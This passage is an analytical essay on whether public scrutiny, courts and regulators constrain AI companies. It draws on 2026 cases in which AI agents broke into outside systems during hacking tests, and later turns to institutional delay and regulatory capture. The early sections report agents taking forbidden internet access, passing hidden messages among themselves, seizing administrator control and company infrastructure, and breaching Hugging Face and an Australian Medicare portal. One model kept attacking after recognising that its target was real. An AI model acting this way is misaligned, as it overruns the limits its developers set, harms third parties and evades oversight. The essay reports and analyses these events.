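Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. That incentive may have weakened since then. The American Economic Association notes that unions have lost power and many local newspapers are struggling.

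These results probably overstate the effect publicity could have on AI companies. OSHA's inspectors had already established the facts and fined the employer, and neighbouring employers knew an inspector could visit them next. The study therefore measures the effect of publicity backed by enforcement. AI companies seldom face an inspector, although they depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere.

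### The agent break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from four companies broke into other organisations' computers. Most were being tested on their hacking ability, and the companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure it. The companies disclosed some of the break-ins themselves. Others became public through the victim, an Australian prime minister, or the news outlets The Information and The Wall Street Journal.

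| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (attacker unknown); 21 July (OpenAI identified) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta model, one organisation | No date given | No date given | 5 August | Insiders, through The Information; Meta confirmed it |
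| Google model, three companies | May | No date given; the testing company alerted its clients in late July | By 18 September | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack on its own. It reported it to law enforcement and published an account without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

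OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving each other messages in May on an internal software storage service. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert during a test of hacking ability led responders to the messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and tightened the rules, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

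Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' files, which contained Hugging Face passwords. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Without that exchange, the public might have known about the attack for much longer before learning whose agents had carried it out.

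OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one test, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models involved stopped.

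Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and without it the victims would probably never have found out. As with OSHA's press releases, publicity about one company changed what another did. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had a practical reason to look for a similar flaw.

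Meta and Google were less forthcoming. Both used Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's incidents. Meta's case became public when insiders spoke to The Information for Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning that the model had not broken out of a sealed test environment.

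Google's model, Gemini, guessed a password at one company and used login details it found online to enter two others. Google told the victims but thought the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports. Publicly announcing every harmless intrusion would make the serious ones harder to notice, but Google's approach lets the company whose model broke in decide whether the public should know.

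### How Australia found out

The Medicare case shows that disclosure can be slow even when a company volunteers the information. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack.

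Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to trace how news of the breach reached the government. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, but waited until 10 September to send an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

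The government also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. Victims of a break-in often have reasons to keep quiet, so the public may not find out even after the company has told the victims.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 14 weeks after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

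### Which responses scrutiny caused

OpenAI took its first measures because of its own investigation. The company began containing the agents on 20 July, a day before it told the public. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of models responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. The agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the company would very probably have stopped them even if nobody outside had known.

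Outside disclosure explains more of Anthropic's response. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review that OpenAI's announcement had prompted. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also reports a temporary halt in training.

The cause of OpenAI's wider pause in late September is less clear. Some press accounts tied it to an agent that had got past a network filter during training a few days earlier, and others to the news that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. If the filter incident was the reason, OpenAI's monitoring explains the pause, but if it was the news about the websites, outside pressure is more likely to have played a part.

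Scrutiny more plausibly explains the change in how OpenAI treats victims. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, shortly before Kwon appeared at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. It had taken at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, even though it was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack. The faster warning came only after Albanese publicly criticised the delay. Kwon also credited new real-time monitoring, without which OpenAI could hardly have reported the hack so quickly.

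Politicians asked many questions, but these produced fewer clear results. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta on 7 August to request a detailed timeline and ask whether it had told any federal agency. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies. According to press reports, that investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The White House's main response that month was a voluntary accord with the companies.

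The commercial cost seems to have been small, at least for Anthropic. It disclosed its three break-ins in July and a fourth later, yet its share sale in November set a record. An Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the fourth disclosure came after that resignation, though this doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the disclosure.

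### An independent report on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, to work with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents had joined the attack.

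OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total. Their remit covered a single week, which excluded the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive thinks that takeover is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said their view of the attack changed in big ways over the six days, and that they grasped some of the main ideas only on the last day.

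The team had too much material to read, so it used AI to analyse the agents' records. One of its tools was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting they might not have detected a lie.

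METR also has a reason to avoid antagonizing AI companies, because its work depends on strong relationships with them, as a footnote in its report acknowledges. That doesn't make its findings wrong, and they embarrassed OpenAI a good deal. But OpenAI could have refused the investigation or limited it more tightly.

Outsiders can sometimes discover what a company's AI agents have done without needing the company's permission. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that a separate group of researchers found about 18,000 messages from OpenAI agents, dating back to May, on an obscure German wiki. They could find the messages only because the wiki was public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead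 or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

### Employees who speak and companies that must report

Employees often know about a problem long before anyone else. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat within days. This is one of the clearest cases of scrutiny changing an AI company's behaviour. It probably worked because the story upset current employees, who held the same kind of shares.

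The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed.

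California's law on frontier developers meets part of that request. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't protect someone who reports the same concern to a newspaper, so the insiders who revealed Meta's break-in might have had no protection under this law, even if their jobs qualified.

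The law's reporting duty is also narrow. It covers "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether it qualifies. Reports that California receives are exempt from its public records law.

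US Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The New York Times that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary, which is broadly true at the federal level. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this.

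A useful reporting law would have to cover near misses as well as injuries, since nobody was hurt in any of the 2026 break-ins. It would also need to name an office that monitors its inbox for reports. But searching for incidents can be expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review old records, which would come to over $180 million in a year. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. A small developer couldn't afford a search on that scale, though it would have far fewer records to check.

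### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns against data centres put pressure on the supply of computing power rather than on any particular use of AI. Residents usually object to the electricity and water a site would use, its noise, or tax breaks for its owner. They don't need to know anything about the models, and they can appeal to officials who control land and permits.

Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, reported that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals may exaggerate the effect, because a project can stall for several reasons and its developer can often build elsewhere.

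The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre that residents feared would use too much water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with a cooling system that needs much less water, and state regulators approved its electricity contract that December. By then, the opposition had changed the project and probably delayed it, but had not stopped it.

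Protests against data centres can limit both the development and use of AI, since companies need data centres for both. But they can't target particular uses, because the same data centre could run a hospital's triage agent or a hacking test. If enough places refused to host data centres, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and the companies best able to pay would get most of it.

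### Whether worried people use AI less

Polls show considerable public concern about AI. An August 2026 survey by JWS Research found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity and 28% were conflicted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Respondents did not yet know about the Medicare breach, so it can't explain their concern.

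The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share had been 52% in 2023. Despite this concern, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% over roughly the same two years.

These national figures can't show whether worried people limit their use of AI. Use might have grown faster without the concern, and the new users may have come mainly from the less worried half. People may also keep some things, such as their medical history, out of a chatbot, which can't be detected by asking only whether they have ever used one. Others have little choice about using AI, because their employer or a software supplier switches it on.

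Public concern may have more influence on politicians than on users. An Australian who distrusts OpenAI can stop using ChatGPT, but that wouldn't have kept an OpenAI agent out of the Medicare portal. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for it.

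## The objection that institutions are too slow

Australia plans to pass its AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model behind that agent. People who think institutions are too slow to constrain AI have cases like this in mind. They claim that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that by the time institutions do respond, the harm is done or has become too hard to undo. The second claim matters more, because a late response may be good enough if the harm can be repaired.

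### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known version of the objection comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Later the harms are clear, but the technology is hard to change because businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it. The hospital could easily refuse its triage agent before installing it, but nobody would know which patients it would misrank. Five years later the hospital would have the records to find out, but its nurses might no longer know how to triage without the agent.

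Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) notes that he favoured governance that adapts as new evidence arrives.

He may also have overstated how easy it is to act early. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as requirements for controlling a risk. Political support is often weakest before anyone has been hurt. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when they had the evidence and a reason everyone could understand.

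Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, use "the pacing problem" to mean the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. Gary Marchant argues in his chapter that the gap is growing because computing and biology have advanced exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied the deadlines for cleaning up polluted air to a particular ozone standard. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically, but Congress did not specify what would happen to the deadlines when the agency did so.

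Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if AI developed slowly, because people would still come to depend on it before they understood it. Faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem but could make the dilemma worse by setting rules before anyone knew what they should cover.

### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

An institution can be slow to notice a harm, decide what to do about it, or enforce its decision.

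OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and the public heard about it six weeks later. In the Robodebt case, tribunals began ruling against the Australian government in 2017, but the government took more than two years to act on their decisions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the requirements for emergency triage and other listed high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027. A law requiring companies to report incidents sooner would have helped with the OpenAI delay but not the EU one.

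Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a similar division for AI-controlled robots, but adds the delay before help reaches the workers who lose out. The effects on these workers are especially hard to notice. If robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while people still pick and pack, employment statistics don't capture the change because the jobs survive. Liu proposes that a delay ends only when a response changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers actual support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that test, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices has not ended any delay.

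The table compares cases from earlier sections with the latest official figure for American federal courts, from U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*.

| Case | From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 79 months |
| Robodebt | Launch, 2015 | Court declaration, November 2019 | More than 4 years |
| EU AI Act, first bans | Proposal, April 2021 | Bans apply, February 2025 | 45 months |
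| US federal civil cases that reach trial | Filing | Trial | 33.7 months (median, year to June 2026) |
| The Raines' suit against OpenAI | Filing, August 2025 | No verdict by early November 2026 | 14 months so far |
| Anthropic's suit in San Francisco | Filing, March 2026 | Final ruling, August 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Medicare portal breach | Break-in, June 2026 | Public disclosure, September 2026 | 14 weeks |
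| Cruise's driverless permits | Collision, October 2023 | Suspension, the same month | 3 weeks |

These times don't all measure the same thing, but the differences are large enough to matter. California could suspend Cruise's permits in three weeks because the permits already existed and the accident was easy to attribute. Anthropic got a provisional order within a month of suing, long before the final ruling. The longest delays came where a legislature had to write new law, or where a government kept using a system it had good reason to think was unlawful.

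The federal median time to trial has also grown, from 28.3 months in the year to June 2021 to a peak of 35.7 in 2023. But of the 355,243 civil cases that closed in the year to September 2025, 1,462, or 0.4%, ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. Many of the chatbot suits are in state courts, so the federal median is only a rough guide to how long they will take.

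### What 64-fold growth would mean

People who think such delays are fatal often start with a calculation. If some measure of AI doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>m/d</sup> over m months. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold (six doublings) during a two-year delay and roughly 340-fold during the median wait for a federal trial.

The measure people usually have in mind is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months.

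The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks AI agents could complete reliably grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year. Tripling in a year means doubling about every 7.6 months, which gives ninefold growth over two years instead of 64-fold.

METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months would reach 16 hours after 16 months, so METR could not use those tasks to reliably check the last eight months of the two-year calculation.

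Even if the growth were exactly 64-fold, AI's influence on society would not have grown 64-fold. A hospital can't use an agent that fails half the time to run its emergency queue, even if the agent can attempt long tasks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this the "capability-reliability gap" and compares two systems that learned from experience. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam revealed little about whether it could practise law.

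AI adoption can grow much more slowly than AI capabilities. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, while an AI time horizon that doubled every four months would have quadrupled in the same period.

The calculation does show how quickly a rule can go out of date if it describes what AI systems do. Prabhakar and colleagues note that an agent can take several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policies often don't specify who has authority over such actions or when a person must intervene. A rule written for software that only gives advice may leave these matters unsettled, even if few organisations use agents yet.

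### Whether lawsuits work before a verdict

One reply is that companies respond to the lawsuits they expect, so liability can deter harm years before a trial. If a company expects to lose $100 million in 33.7 months and discounts future costs at 10% a year, it will treat the loss as a cost of about $77 million today, so the wait removes only about a quarter of the deterrent. For a start-up with a 50% chance of closing before the trial, the figure falls to about $38 million.

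The evidence partly supports this reply. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat about a year after Megan Garcia sued it, without a verdict in her case, and some insurers sought to exclude AI claims before any chatbot injury case had reached a verdict. But companies can plan for liability only if they can predict what courts will decide. No verdict has yet established what a chatbot company owes the family of a user who dies, so an optimistic company can assume it will owe nothing. The first few verdicts are therefore important far beyond the damages they award, and delays matter most in those cases.

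A related reply is that existing law covers new products immediately. Negligence and consumer protection law applied to ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, so eight states could sue OpenAI without waiting for Congress. General laws also last longer than rules written for one new technology. In the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, Lyria Bennett Moses warns that such rules are often based on a temporary state of the technology and may unfairly benefit narrow groups. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on governing AI, adds that early attempts to regulate online activity sometimes reached too far.

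This reply is correct about when the duty begins, but people may argue for years about what the duty requires. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a "product", and the FDA has not settled when a conversation with one becomes medical care. Old law at least lets victims sue while these arguments continue.

### When delay keeps a product out

Slow institutions can constrain AI more than fast ones when a product needs approval before it can be used. If the FDA takes another six months to review stroke software, hospitals go without it for six more months. A public buyer that delays its decision also goes without the product in the meantime.

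Delay keeps a product off the market if the law requires approval first, but leaves it on sale if companies may sell it until someone stops them. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which gives hospitals more time to install triage agents that may then largely escape those duties. Whether the law requires approval before sale therefore matters more than how fast officials work.

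Barring medical devices until regulators approve them has drawbacks. It keeps good devices from patients as well as bad ones, and long waits create pressure for exceptions such as the FDA's TEMPO pilot. People can also turn to products that need no approval, such as a general chatbot. Mandatory approval is the best answer to the objection that institutions are too slow, but it covers only a small part of what people do with AI.

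### Whether adoption is slow and rules can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that institutions have time because organisations adopt AI slowly when the stakes are high. This is plausible for an agent that manages a hospital's queue, but much less plausible for a chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone.

Falling prices also make it riskier to count on slow adoption. Prabhakar and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of equally good answers from an AI system fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024, halving about every three months. They argue that this leaves governments less time to develop purchasing rules and oversight. For robots, Liu expects the cost of machinery, safety certification and workplace changes to slow the first installations. But once the machines are in place, a software update could spread a new ability faster than regulators can adjust.

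Legislators can also write rules that are easier to update. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes the EU AI Act as an attempt at "future-proof" law, flexible enough to stay current as the technology changes. Marchant's suggestions include periodic reviews, specialist courts, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it.

These methods have a mixed record. According to the volume's introduction, legislators often renew expiring rules without seriously reconsidering them. American agencies can skip most of the usual consultation by issuing a "direct final rule", but a single objection forces them to withdraw it, so the method can be used to correct a definition but is nearly useless for anything an AI company would oppose. Broad principles leave more room for new technology, but they can leave companies unsure what is required and can turn into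 detailed rules over time.

The EU's experience suggests that speed depends partly on what the change is for. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but about eight months to pass the amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponement had a practical justification, because the technical standards were late. But the amendment also shows that the EU can change its AI law quickly when enough governments and companies want it to.

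### Courts with more to read

The most hopeful reply is that institutions can use AI too. A regulator could use it to read incident reports, and a court could use it to sort new cases. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used it to analyse the agents' records, with mixed results.

People who bring work to an institution may benefit from AI before the institution does. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied people who file federal civil cases without a lawyer, comparing filings before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study used records of about 2.8 million cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions.

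People without lawyers filed 11.33% of the cases before that date and 16.94% after it. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, their share was 22.3%. The share was almost flat before ChatGPT and rose by about three percentage points a year afterwards. The average number of cases they filed per quarter grew from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by people with lawyers fell by 3.2%.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from two categories in which self-representation had risen sharply. The test scored each complaint on three features common in AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly. After subtracting that baseline, the share of high-scoring complaints was 13.9% among those written without a court form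 after ChatGPT's release.

| Freely written complaints after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| First case the study found from that plaintiff | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at an early stage, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse, though the study found no significant difference in how often plaintiffs won. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may supply citations when courts want specific facts, that easier drafting may bring in weaker cases, and that a chatbot's agreement may persuade people that a poor claim is a good one. Some of the new plaintiffs will have had good claims they could not have brought before, so the extra filings aren't simply a burden.

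The study can't show that AI caused the increase. If the earlier average had continued, courts would have received 35% fewer self-represented cases after ChatGPT's release, but only 13.9% of complaints had visible signs of AI. Either the test missed much of the AI use, or something else also drove people to file.

Cohen-Sasson argues that litigants can start using a chatbot at once, while courts must first deal with procurement, ethics and reliability. That is very probably true, but the extra work is still modest. The increase comes to about 13 more cases a year for each of the 677 federal district judgeships, which averaged 678 filings each in the year to June 2026. The median wait for a civil trial fell that year from 34.1 to 33.7 months. AI seems to be adding to the courts' work before it reduces it, but the national figures don't yet show that it has slowed them down.

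### Harms that cannot wait

The damage done by a late response depends on how the harm grows and whether anyone can repair it. The Australian government wrongly collected A$751 million through its Robodebt scheme in a little over four years, or roughly A$14 million a month. If it collected the money at a steady rate, a ruling a year earlier would have spared people about A$170 million. The delay was shameful, and although the government could still refund the money, it could not undo the distress.

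Speed matters more when a harm grows exponentially. If losses from AI-written scams doubled every four months, about half of the losses up to any date would have occurred in the previous four months. Acting four months sooner would therefore roughly halve the total. Trials are far too slow to respond in that time, and even a quick regulator would need good reporting to see the trend early enough.

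For some harms, any response that comes afterwards is too late. A court can't bring a dead patient back to life, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson reportedly said a full decision could take several years. The fear was unfounded, but if it had been correct, only an interim order could have come in time to prevent the harm.

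Required approval, purchasing conditions and interim orders can delay or prevent harm. Expected liability can too, if the company could afford to pay and takes the risk seriously. Verdicts, fines and most public scrutiny come after the harm, so they can protect only people who might be harmed later. They work well for harms that recur on a small scale, such as a triage agent's mistakes, because each case gives the hospital or vendor a reason to prevent the next one.

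Controls that can act early are weakest where a late response would do the most damage. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that detects strokes, but California's law on frontier developers gives officials no power to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market, but by then people may already have copied or misused it.

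## The objection that institutions are captured

California could pass a law letting its officials stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Some critics doubt that such a law would pass in a useful form, because AI companies would block or weaken it. This objection is more fundamental than the complaint that institutions are too slow, since a captured institution could act quickly and still leave AI unconstrained.

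### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants and that the regulation then works mainly for its benefit. ProMarket (2021) traces part of his explanation to Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a weaker rule on triage agents saves five vendors $10 million each and costs 50 million patients $2 each. The patients lose $100 million, twice what the vendors gain, but no patient loses enough to make attending a hearing worthwhile. The vendors will hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and offer jobs to officials who leave government.

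In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A later ProMarket assessment lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, because Stigler presented capture as the general rule.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard for proving capture. It requires identifying a public interest and showing that regulation repeatedly moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove it.

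Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, while under strong capture it does more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter think that most and perhaps all regulation suffers from weak capture, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

Suppose the FDA stopped reviewing emergency triage agents. It would be capture if the agency kept waiving reviews that the law required because vendors supplied its evidence and hired its staff. A vendor's request alone would be lobbying, which the agency could have ignored. If the FDA's own data showed that reviews delayed good products without catching bad ones, the agency and the vendor would agree. If voters had elected a Congress that promised to end the reviews, patient groups would have lost an ordinary political fight.

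The public interest is usually the hardest part to establish, because people disagree about it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for medical devices but less well for AI in general, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. This method also can't detect capture if the industry shaped the statute.

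### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture in the United States would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these routes of influence:

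| Route | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and argue for their positions | 13 |
| Academic capture | Industry money affects what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers defer to prestigious people in the industry | 7 |
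| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Most of these routes don't require anyone to ask an official for a favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant technology companies. Officials may then adopt the industry's view in good faith. The interviews help identify where to look for influence, but the opinions of 17 experts can't show that any of these routes changed a particular policy.

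### The campaign against state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, President Trump sought to curb state AI laws through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

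Some states have retreated from regulating AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says it removes many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House told the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

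Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" photographs of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. xAI has appealed.

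This campaign partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. Companies clearly wanted fewer state rules and acted to get them, and the law in Colorado changed in their favor. But there is a respectable case that a single national rule would serve the public better. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the association's head, Matt Schruers, complains that some states require age checks while restricting the data needed to carry them out. It is also unproven that the industry caused the executive order, because the president had his own reasons.

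By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

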